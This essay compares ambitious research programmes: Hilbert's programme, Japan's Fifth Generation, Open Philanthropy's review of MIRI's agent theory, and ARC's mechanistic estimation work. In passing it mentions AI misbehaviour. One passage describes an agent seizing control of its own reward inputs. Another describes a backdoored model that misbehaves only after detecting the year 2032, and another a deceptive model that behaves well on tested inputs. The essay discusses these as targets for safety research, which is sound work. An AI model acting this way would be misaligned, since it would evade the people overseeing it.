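A common explanation for the disappointment is that general-purpose computers overtook ICOT's special ones, much as general AI progress later overtook the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. There is good evidence that this happened. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers saw uncompetitive hardware as its main failure. Warren found that advanced commercial processors already equalled the PSI machines. Even Bibel, who expected specialised machines to win eventually, accepted that ordinary ones were improving fast enough to catch up before a special machine was ready.

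The arithmetic supports this too. Kahaner's summary shows the speed of one ICOT processor quadrupling about every three years. If commercial processors improved at the same rate, a design twice as fast as its rivals would lose its lead in 18 months, and one four times as fast would lose it in three years, about as long as one stage of the project.

But slow hardware can't be the whole explanation. Feigenbaum and Shrobe attribute the computer companies' disenchantment to a lack of applications that customers found effective and to a language outside the mainstream. Faster machines would not have fixed either problem. The follow-on project moved the software to ordinary computers, and the language still did not catch on. Once ordinary computers had overtaken ICOT's machines, customers had few other reasons to buy them.

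The answer to McCarthy's question about common sense was therefore the most informative early sign. The project had a schedule for its processors, but nobody was working on one of the hardest conditions for its success. A funder could likewise ask the Off-Switch Project who is working on its hardest conditions. If all five mathematicians are proving lemmas and none is studying whether real neural networks fit the assumptions, good progress on the lemmas is little evidence that the project will succeed. Warren also criticised the fixed phases and hardware deliverables, which left ICOT little room to change direction. Checkpoints should give a funder reason to reconsider the plan, but ICOT's milestones mostly committed it to continuing.

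### Conditions stated precisely

All four programmes had at least one condition precise enough for an outsider to check.

| Programme | Precise condition | Outcome | What the condition left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's programme | A finitary proof of consistency | Ruled out in 1931 | Whether consistency is a reason to believe mathematics |
| Homomorphic encryption | A secure scheme that adds and multiplies | Found in 2009 | Speed |
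| Quantum error correction | Physical errors below the threshold | Met in 2024 | The number of qubits, and uses for them |
| Fifth Generation | 100 million inferences per second | Met by 1992 | Rival computers, and uses for the machines |

A precise condition made it easier to tell afterwards whether a programme had met it. Gödel needed an exact statement of consistency before he could show that a system can't prove its own consistency, and the remaining argument was over the word "finitary", which Hilbert had left vague. But precision did not always help people forecast. The question about encryption was stated exactly 31 years before it was answered, and people still could not predict when the answer would come.

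A numerical target is more useful than a yes-or-no question because it can show how far there is to go. Both the quantum programme and the Fifth Generation had one. The quantum threshold came from a theorem about what happens on either side of it. Extra qubits help below the threshold, so crossing it removes an obstacle. The Fifth Generation's target of 100 million inferences per second came from a planning committee, and reaching that speed made nothing in particular possible. The target also took no account of competitors. A target of running real programs twice as fast as a commercial computer of the same price would have exposed the problem years earlier.

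A judge also has to decide whether to compare the numbers with a programme's plan or with its vision. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* compares the vision behind the Fifth Generation to Hilbert's programme and predicts that it will inspire researchers for many years, but assesses ICOT against its practical plan. That is fair to the engineers, who can only be responsible for the plan. But most of the public excitement, and presumably some of the money, had come from the vision. If the Off-Switch team asks for money because its theorem could prevent a catastrophe, the funder shouldn't be satisfied just because the team published four papers a year.

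### By-products

Hilbert's programme failed at its main goal but was still one of the most productive efforts in the history of logic. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, credits it with the first treatment of first-order logic, the standard logic of modern mathematics, as a separate system. It also led to proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs, and Gentzen developed new formal systems while looking for consistency proofs. Gödel was trying to prove analysis consistent when he found the incompleteness theorems that refuted the programme.

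Its largest by-product came from the decision problem. A mathematician can show that a procedure exists by describing one, but showing that none exists requires defining what counts as a procedure and ruling out every possible one. Turing therefore had to define mechanical computation exactly, which he did by describing an imaginary machine. That definition became a foundation of computer science. The partial solutions from the 1920s also proved useful, because computer scientists now use many algorithms to decide questions in different parts of logic.

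The programme's share of the credit is harder to judge. Church reached the same negative answer as Turing in the same year, so the discovery would have been made even if one of them had never worked on the problem. But it depended on Hilbert's group having asked an exact question that other people wanted to answer. This is some reason to fund work on stating important problems precisely, even if the people doing it hope for an answer that turns out to be wrong.

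The Fifth Generation project had smaller by-products. Warren lists a large boost to logic programming, better connections between Japanese and foreign researchers, and new research institutes in Sweden and Germany modelled on ICOT. He also counts the competing programmes that Britain and the United States started partly out of alarm. Whether these benefits justified 54 billion yen depends on what else the money could have bought, and none of the evaluators tried to work that out.

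By-products supplied nearly all of the value in two of the four programmes. In the other two, most of the value lies in the original goal, or will if large quantum computers are built. An alignment funder should be careful about relying on this pattern, because Hilbert's by-products had no deadline. Turing's definition would have been just as useful to computer scientists if he had found it in 1946. A by-product of the Off-Switch Project may be good mathematics but will do nothing for safety if it comes after dangerous AI.

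### The missing failures

Two of these programmes reached their theorists' goal, or at least the hardest part of it, and the other two produced something of lasting value. But people write histories of programmes that mattered, and a group that spent ten years on a theory, proved nothing of interest and dispersed is unlikely to have an encyclopedia entry. These four cases therefore don't show that an ambitious theory has a 50% chance of success, or that it will always produce something of value.

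Suppose that 10 of 100 ambitious programmes reached their main goal. Of the 90 that failed, 9 produced a famous by-product and 81 produced nothing that anyone remembers. A historian looking back would find only the 10 successes and the 9 memorable failures. Generalising from these 19 would lead to two errors. The historian would put the success rate at 53%, when it is really 10%, and would conclude that every failure produces a valuable by-product, when only one in ten did. The second error is more tempting for a supporter of theory, because it makes even failed programmes look worthwhile.

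Choosing four cases to compare adds another selection bias, since whoever chooses them will prefer cases with clear lessons. Hindsight also affects which early signs seem important. McCarthy's doubts about the Fifth Generation look wise because the project disappointed, while Haroche and Raimond's doubts about quantum computers look less wise now. A funder in 1996 would have had trouble telling which kind of expert doubt to trust.

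The histories can still disprove general rules, because one counterexample is enough. A precise problem can stay unsolved for 30 years and then be solved by a student, as happened with homomorphic encryption. Researchers can make steady progress on special cases of a problem whose general case is impossible to solve, as they did with the decision problem. A project can also meet its main numerical target and still have few users, as the Fifth Generation did.

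To estimate a success rate, a researcher would have to choose the cases before knowing how they ended. One way is to trace every theoretical project that a particular agency funded in a particular year, including those that left only a final report. Another is to study the programmes that other countries started in response to the Fifth Generation. These are much less well known, but they began at about the same time with similar ambitions, and their selection would not depend on their results.

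## How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's theory of agents

In 2016 Open Philanthropy published its opinion of MIRI's theory, and its reasons, before anyone knew how the work would turn out, so the assessment is free of the hindsight that can shape histories of older programmes. The funder commissioned expert reviews, released many of them and explained how it used them to decide how much money to give. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, estimated the probability that the theory would help.

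### A theory of ideal reasoning

MIRI used the term "highly reliable agent design" for its mathematical account of ideal reasoning and decision-making. The account could leave out how much computing power an agent would need.

Researchers already had part of such an account. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that guesses what comes next in a stream of ones and zeros. It considers every computer program that could be producing the stream, and gives simpler programs more weight. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea to an agent, called AIXI, that also chooses actions to get as much reward as possible. No computer could run either, but both are exact descriptions of what an ideal learner would do.

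Soares and Fallenstein object that Solomonoff induction and AIXI both treat the learner as separate from the world it learns about, whereas a real AI system runs on a machine inside that world. An agent like AIXI also receives its reward through its observations, so a capable one might seize control of its own inputs instead of doing what its designers wanted. Even a simple goal such as making diamonds is hard to specify. The designers might define a diamond by its arrangement of atoms, but the agent might come to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, with nothing labelled "atom" in its description.

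MIRI therefore studied agents that are part of the world they model, decisions by agents that others can copy or predict, and reasoning about agents smarter than the reasoner. Its other main topic was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that someone could work out with enough time.

Dewey (2017) had trouble getting a crisp argument for this work out of many conversations, and settled on a simple one in *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*. According to this argument, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene beyond some point. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how their system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should develop that account first.

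Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted most of this in a reply under the post but revised the part about mistakes. He said that early design choices that look small can make a system extremely hard to align later. The designers of the C programming language made a choice like this in the early 1970s, when they marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security flaws. Soares did not think an AI system's code had to be free of bugs or proven safe, and he expected that a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working.

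### Prices for unproved claims

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. The definition of π determines its trillion-trillionth digit, so a reasoner who follows all the logical consequences of that definition must give "the digit is 5" a probability of either 0 or 1. A person who can't compute the digit would sensibly say 10%. An AI system also has limited time to think, so it faces the same problem whenever it tries to predict what a long-running program, including its own, will do.

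MIRI wrote two papers on parts of the problem. One gave a method that respects logical relations, so two claims that can't both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, it would assign equal probabilities to 5 and 3 for a distant digit. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explains that the simple ways of getting these two abilities turned out to be incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in September 2016.

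Logical induction treats the probability of a mathematical claim as the betting-market price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true. The algorithm keeps adjusting its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the algorithm kept charging 20 cents for tickets on "this digit is 5" when the digit was too distant to compute in time. A trader could sell a ticket on each such digit, pay out on about a tenth of them, and gain an average of 10 cents per ticket forever. The rule forbids this, so the price has to approach 10 cents. The same rule keeps prices logically consistent. If tickets on two incompatible claims cost 60 cents each, a trader could sell both for $1.20 and never pay out more than $1.

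A single requirement therefore produces both the abilities that MIRI had failed to combine. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. MIRI was looking for an ideal that practical systems might approximate, like Shannon's description of perfect chess play.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how relevant the agenda was to reducing the risks of advanced AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on getting HOL, a system for checking proofs, to reason about itself. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, because a larger grant would have paid for more new staff.

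Four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisors to each paper. Eight outside academics, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, also wrote reviews. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up yet and wanted it kept confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and afterwards the staff and advisors met for a whole day.

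Open Philanthropy's advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing risk, though some thought it could be beneficial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unremarkable. Open Philanthropy described the total output as what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisors thought a supervised student would produce substantially more.

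The comparison measures finished results, but Soares, replying to comments on a 2016 fundraising post, was more impressed by Garrabrant's insight that AIXI lacked two particular abilities and that the obvious ways of supplying them conflicted. One of the proofs had taken less than a week. A student in an established field gets such questions from a supervisor. But a funder can count a good question as progress only if it can tell that the question is good, and the reviewers mostly didn't see why these questions mattered.

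Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought it could defend any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million, and picked one that would signal its attitude accurately. Most of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers, so the amount is not an estimate of what the theory was worth. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and might again do something equally valuable and unforeseen. It might also attract technical people to the field. It had just announced an additional agenda closer to machine learning, which might suit the advisors better. MIRI's senior staff had also spent so much time on the review that Open Philanthropy felt it owed them something.

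Open Philanthropy had difficulty finding qualified reviewers, partly because of how MIRI had chosen its problems. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately picked topics that few other people studied. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because it already had an active research community. An agenda chosen this way will have few independent experts to judge it. A commenter under Dewey's post noticed that all four advisors had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and worried that they shared a blind spot. Christiano was a partial exception, since he had started with MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning. He was also the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy took this as a reason to doubt its own verdict, because his optimism might have come from a deeper understanding of the problem.

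### An unfavourable review that MIRI predicted

Before the reviews began, Soares forecast what the outside reviewers would think of each paper.

| Subject of the paper | Good | "Meh" | Bad | Reviewers' actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting logical relations | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Learning from patterns | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressed |
| Predicting what is too slow to compute | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
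| Self-reference in HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressed |

If the four forecasts are independent, they imply about an even chance that at least one paper would do well. One did, and Soares had given that paper only a 10% chance. Soares predicted the general reception better than he predicted which paper would succeed.

MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that was right, their verdict was no evidence about progress, because they were equally likely to be unimpressed either way. But a group that had achieved nothing could make the same prediction, and it would come true, so the prediction's accuracy doesn't count for or against MIRI. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling way to measure progress other than the long conversations it was already having.

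A different choice of papers might have helped a little. Soares thought a paper about agents that learn to predict one another had at least a 40% chance of being well received, and a leading AI conference accepted it. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. Soares later said he had meant to warn that the chosen papers revealed little about MIRI's technical output, but that the funder thought he was questioning only the outside reviewers' opinions of the papers.

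In his published response to the reviews, Soares conceded a good deal. One reviewer had found gaps in a paper's proof, and MIRI posted a clarification. Another thought the same paper added very little to existing knowledge, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review. An advisor wanted more work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI.

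Soares thought the main disagreements were about two other questions, which a review of individual papers could not settle. He expected aligning AI smarter than people, without a principled understanding of how it reasons, to be much harder than the advisors expected. He also thought it more likely than they did that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first.

The two sides also had trouble understanding each other. Soares admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions about which specific failure each problem would prevent, even though MIRI mostly didn't choose problems that way. Midway through, Dewey wrote a summary of MIRI's views that revealed many misunderstandings. A critic in the same discussion thought that bad research was a better explanation than bad communication, and that blaming the reviewers' lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a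 mystical tradition than a research group". Both explanations could be partly true. As Dewey's summary suggests, a judge could take the easy precaution of writing out the researchers' argument in the first week and asking them to correct it.

### Where Dewey's 10% comes from

Dewey gives four approximate figures:

- There is a 25% chance that the theory will apply to advanced AI systems.
- There is a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, around the time advanced AI first becomes possible, if they did little other alignment research.
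- Dewey is 75% confident that other research looks more promising, especially research on training AI to reason from human examples and feedback.
- There is a 10% chance that a mature theory would significantly help once researchers have also done a reasonable amount of that other work. This is the figure Dewey considers relevant to decisions.

The 25% is low because Dewey knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had called AIXI a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was promising much more. The theory might also apply to real systems without being useful, since someone might describe a neural network as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's predictor and still learn nothing about how the network could fail.

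Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes, and with Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causes. Bayesian probability helps engineers understand why a learning method works, and a theory of logical uncertainty might do the same for abstract reasoning. But these precedents are all famous successes. A reader of the post suggested a more modest comparison with temporal logic, which programmers use to state requirements such as "every process that asks for a resource eventually gets it". Temporal logic describes only a small part of any program, but it helps programmers avoid a difficult class of errors. MIRI's theory might similarly help without completely describing an AI system.

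Dewey's 20% also reflects how few AI researchers supported the work. This could be explained by MIRI's position outside universities and its unfamiliar writing style. Dewey accepted that explanation for MIRI's decision theory, which most philosophers had ignored but a few had studied seriously and thought good. The explanation was less convincing for the rest of the agenda, because other topics MIRI had promoted, such as making AI accept correction, had attracted academic researchers despite the style.

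The more promising research was based largely on Christiano's ideas. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve, and to check with people when it is in an unfamiliar situation. A rough understanding of human values would be enough for the system to know that people don't want to be killed, and that it should ask them what to do without manipulating them. A commenter objected that this approach might look better only because fewer people had searched it for flaws. Christiano answered that it was also easier to criticise because it was more concrete and included code that critics could examine.

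Multiplying a 20% chance that a mature theory would help by a 25% chance that other research doesn't make it unnecessary gives 5%. Dewey's last figure, 10%, is twice that. The post does not show a calculation, but it contains several reasons for a higher number.

The two doubts are related. The theory matters most if AI can't be made safe without a deep understanding of reasoning, and in that case learning from people is also more likely to fail. Suppose the other research has a 50% chance of success if the theory would help, and an 81% chance if it would not. Its overall chance is still about 75%, but the chance that the theory is both helpful and needed is now 20% × 50%, or 10%. Using the other research's overall 25% chance of failure instead of the conditional 50% would give 5%, which is too low.

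The multiplication also treats the 75% as the chance that the theory has no value, but the figure expresses confidence that other research is more promising, and a less promising theory can still be useful. Dewey mentions that parts of MIRI's work, such as logical uncertainty, might turn out to be necessary for systems that learn from people to be reliable. If the theory would still help in a third of the cases where the other approach works, it would keep 50% of its value instead of 25%, which again gives 10%.

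Dewey also gave weight to MIRI's disagreement. MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and had recognised the risks of AI early, so Dewey thought it would be wrong to give their view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth. For example, if Dewey's own arguments led to 5% and MIRI would have said 80%, giving MIRI's figure a weight of just 7% would raise the average to about 10%. This is a reasonable way to treat informed disagreement, but it makes the estimate harder to check, because Dewey doesn't say how much weight MIRI's view received or whether the 20% already included it. A judge who makes such an adjustment should record the estimate before and after it.

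The 10% estimate did not determine how much money to give. Dewey thought MIRI's work would do less than other research to bring people into the field, but that other funders were likely to neglect it, so support would make a real difference if the theory proved important. Dewey concluded that MIRI's size at the time was about right for continuing to collect evidence, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. One reader, who gave the theory somewhat better odds, thought even a 10% chance would justify hiring everyone available.

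### One enthusiastic reviewer

Dewey had been unsure how many strong advocates among AI researchers it would take to change the estimate. Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy found one, a machine learning researcher who had written a very positive review of logical induction, and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and both the wider field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody similarly qualified who was similarly excited. It did not name the researcher or publish the review.

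Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions. But it now had a much firmer basis for thinking that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had by then made several other AI safety grants.

A funder looking for rare, large successes can reasonably give a single review this much weight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a theory is very valuable, and that an outstanding researcher would be enthusiastic about half of all valuable theories and a tenth of the others. One enthusiastic review then raises the 10% to 36%. If the funder instead asks five such researchers, and we learn only that at least one was enthusiastic, the chance rises only to 21%, because at least one of the five would be enthusiastic 41% of the time even if the theory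 weren't valuable. To know how strongly the review of logical induction supported MIRI's work, we would need to know how many people of similar standing had looked at the work and not been enthusiastic.

The critic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, and lost. The winner had the money sent to MIRI. The bet was about the funder's opinion, which is much easier to forecast than whether the theory would work.

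### Ten years later

The advisors' warning about deep learning has held up well so far. Their 20-year period ends in 2036, but the AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 already came from deep learning, and MIRI's theory did not change which kind of advanced AI people built first. Ngo (2026), whose retrospective *What just happened?* cites Dewey's post, is far more sympathetic to MIRI than the advisors were. But in the discussion below the retrospective, Ngo accepts that people were right to expect existing methods to lead towards general AI without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence.

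Ngo adds that this expectation was both a prediction and a research strategy, and that the two are less connected than they seem. The advisors could be right about how companies would build AI and still be wrong about which research would make it safe. Developers now routinely train models on human feedback, which fits Dewey's preference, but nobody knows whether such methods will work on systems far more capable than people. In a follow-up, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers who chose the more practical route played a major role in advancing AI's capabilities. Dewey's figures compare how much each kind of research might help but don't account for the harm it might do.

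MIRI's own announcements were not a verdict on its theory of agents. In 2020 it said that a research programme it had started in 2017 and kept partly secret had "largely failed". That programme was separate from highly reliable agent design, which was older and which MIRI had pursued mostly in public. MIRI's later turn to policy doesn't single out the theory either, because by then MIRI was pessimistic about technical alignment research in general, including the kind Dewey preferred.

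In 2015 Soares set a goal for MIRI's theory of agents, which was to develop a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020, meaning a version of AIXI that is part of the world it reasons about. He called the goal very ambitious and thought logical induction was a promising step towards it. MIRI did not meet the goal. This is better evidence about the agenda's progress than the failure of the secret programme, although MIRI could have done useful work and still missed such an ambitious target.

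The confusion between the programmes also affects how we judge the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy justified the grant mainly with a favourable review of logical induction, but gave it as general support, which MIRI could spend on either programme. The review of one line of research may therefore have helped pay for another that the reviewer had not assessed. General support lets researchers change direction when they learn something, but a funder who gives it should judge both the team's best theorem and its ability to choose problems.

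People who know the theory well disagree about what it has achieved. In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, an early contributor to the field calls the work extremely enjoyable mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems companies are now developing. Ngo sees promise in newer work on causal models of agents and on games with many players, which he counts as part of the same tradition. Another commenter thinks intelligence is too complicated for a theory like those of physics. Ngo replies that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and someone else points out that only a few people have seriously tried to develop one.

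We can't score Dewey's 10% against this record, because it was the chance that the theory would help if it matured, and the theory has not matured. Even if we ignore that condition and count the outcome as "no significant help", it is weak evidence. A sceptic who gave the theory a 10% chance of helping gave this outcome a 90% chance, and a supporter who gave the theory 50% gave this outcome 50%. The result therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of 1.8, and it provides almost no evidence about whether Dewey should have said 10% or 5%.

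The funder's doubts may also have contributed to the outcome, but a shortage of money is not a good explanation for the missed target. A commenter on the retrospective complains that one dominant funder distorted how alignment research developed, and the 2016 decision did deprive MIRI of money for four to six researchers. But Dewey understood that MIRI's staff did not consider the organization too small to make steady progress, and the 2017 grant came sooner than anyone had planned. The shortage might still help explain why so few people outside MIRI took up the work.

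Ngo defends MIRI's plan mainly on the grounds that its failure would do little harm. The first step was to understand agents, and failing at that stage would waste salaries without releasing a poorly understood system. The researcher Wei Dai answers that MIRI had also planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that a larger grant in 2016 would have supported that attempt. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a plan from around 2013 that Dai never saw MIRI clearly retract and a former employee's later account. Still, an agenda that starts with harmless research can become dangerous in its last stage, so a funder needs to know which stages its money will pay for.

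Dewey wrote that the evidence most likely to raise his estimate would be an attempt to use a complete theory of reasoning on a real AI system. If the theory was going to apply to advanced systems, early results should already have been useful for existing ones. The discussion under the post suggests AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a candidate. AlphaGo has to judge positions whose consequences it can't fully compute, which is a form of logical uncertainty. MIRI could have tried to predict where such a program would go wrong with its theory. A test like that would have taken much less than ten years, but Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the $3.75 million grant don't mention one.

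## ARC's search for explanations of neural networks

Researchers can partly test ARC's theory in the way Dewey wanted MIRI's to be tested, because ARC's theory is about neural networks and small networks are easy to build.

ARC wants to explain why a network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict rare harmful behaviour, and then train the network until the predicted rate is low enough. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), ARC's Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers in 2026 could try millions of ordinary inputs and never see anything wrong.

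### From explanations to safer training

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how developers might use such predictions. They would build a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a group of AI models that investigates each output at length and labels it catastrophic or harmless. They would then search for kinds of input on which the model often causes a catastrophe, and train the model to do so less often. Both steps require an estimate of how often the detector would go off. Sampling, which means running the model on random inputs, is not a practical way to get that estimate if the detector would go off only once in a billion billion runs.

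Suppose that, according to an explanation of the model, a catastrophe requires three independent things to happen together, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 in 10¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three chances separately would take only about 3 million. This method only works if the explanation is right about independence. As with a staged estimate, a hidden shared cause can make the result wrong. If the three things always happen together, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

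ARC wants an algorithm, rather than people, to use these explanations, which it expects to be about as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that if a chess program stopped trying to win in some games, the algorithm would estimate a lower chance of victory in those games but would never report that the program had stopped trying.

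In June 2026, ARC's Michael Winer listed five ingredients for this plan and frankly described how far ARC had got with each. In the table, a network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that predict a network's average behaviour from its weights | Better than sampling for simple networks with random weights |
| Tools that notice structure as training creates it and pass it to the estimator | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
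| A way to handle real-world inputs, such as people's questions to a chatbot | Barely started, but now a series of well-defined technical problems |
| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward | Neglected, and ARC can't test any proposal for years |
| Anomaly detection, which checks whether an output looks good for the right reasons (optional) | On the back burner, with no precise conjecture |

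The tools for noticing structure matter most now, because the estimators can't handle trained networks without them. Winer wants toy examples that ARC can analyse completely, and calls continued failure to find them "a huge red flag".

ARC also needs access to the training process. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals only which outputs it gives for which inputs. Nobody could explain a finished network scrambled like this, so ARC plans to record structure while training creates it. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out that if a company is still fine-tuning a model it first trained years ago, ARC has missed the start of training and might have to ask the company to train a new one.

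### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose there is a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs that anyone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0, because it counts the hundred known outputs and still uses 0 for the rest. Such caution could matter, even though the estimate looks perverse here, because a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs that people try. A mechanistic estimator can give 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

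The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can nevertheless be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. For every network design there should be an estimator, G. For every setting θ of the weights there should be an explanation, π, that is not much longer than θ. Then, for every error tolerance ε, G should meet three requirements:

- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
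- Its average squared error is no greater than that of sampling 1/ε² inputs.
- It is mechanistic.

An explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer. ARC therefore requires G to answer a question, c, chosen at random from a family too large for π to list all the answers. If m(c) and v(c) are the mean and variance of the network's output for question c over random inputs, the accuracy requirement is

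average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − m(c)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of v(c).

One of ARC's toy cases shows how an explanation can help estimate how often a circuit outputs 1. The circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, but only the first 10 bits affect the output. Those 10 bits have 1,024 combinations, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of them. With 512 runs, sampling is typically off by about 2.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator with an explanation that identifies the 10 bits can check 512 of the combinations and assume that half of the others give 1. Its estimate is then typically off by about 0.9 points. With 1,024 runs, the estimator is exact, while sampling is still typically off by about 1.6 points. Without the explanation, the estimator would treat all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs as separate cases and stay at about 50%, however many it could feasibly check.

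Because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it, ARC has a stronger version of the principle, in which an "explaining" algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation in about the time training takes. This could double the cost of training, an alignment tax that ARC calls small if it avoids a catastrophe.

ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can prove or refute the whole principle yet, though it is possible to test whether a particular estimator beats sampling.

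### Results for random networks

ARC's best result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and, in the standard version, replaces negative results with zero. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate the network's average output on random inputs.

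ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as their averages, variances and correlations. It uses them to estimate the same statistics for the first layer, then for the second, and so on to the output, without running the network on any input. Tracking more complicated statistics makes the estimates more accurate but takes more computing.

For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough ε, ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the width of the network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The best algorithms beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computing used, and sometimes matched its accuracy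 with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For rare events, they sometimes estimated a probability of 1 in 100N to within 30%, using only the computing needed for N samples, which would usually include no such events.

The algorithms often took more time to run than sampling, because ARC had not optimised them for its hardware. They also get worse as networks get deeper. Their most serious limit is that they rely on the weights being random. Training can make particular complicated statistics important, and the algorithms do not identify which ones to track. ARC compares its result to part of the "base case" of a proof by induction, with the step from one stage of training to the next still missing. The base case alone proves nothing about later stages of training, and a network with random weights has no bad intentions to detect.

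ARC replies that a trained network still contains all the mess of a random one, with learned structure on top, so researchers who can't analyse the mess will never know whether they have missed something important. This is a good reason to start with random networks, but it doesn't show that learned structure can be explained too. In November 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. Seven months later, Winer's summary still listed no fully understood example of learned structure.

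In May 2026 ARC opened its random-network problem to the public as the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the competition company AIcrowd. The warm-up networks had 8 hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced the first prize round in June, with $50,000 in prizes and networks of 32 layers, a depth at which ARC's own methods do badly. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced a round with networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, a further $100,000 in prizes, and a closing date of 17 October.

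ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid sampling, and the contest tests this belief by letting entrants use any method. The leading warm-up entries seem to have combined a version of ARC's algorithm with small trained networks. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entry in the last round, averaged a mechanistic estimate with a sampling estimate, weighted three to one, and did better than either alone. The two methods make different errors, which partly cancel. This suggests that sampling still adds information that the available mechanistic methods miss, though it doesn't refute ARC's belief about the best possible method.

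AIcrowd planned to rank the final entries on networks that nobody had seen. It scheduled the results for 1 October, but the deadline for entries later moved. No announcement of the winners seems to have appeared by early December.

### What ARC expected in 2022

ARC began with a different problem, which was how to tell when an AI model makes the same prediction for different reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model could predict the same pictures either because it predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras.

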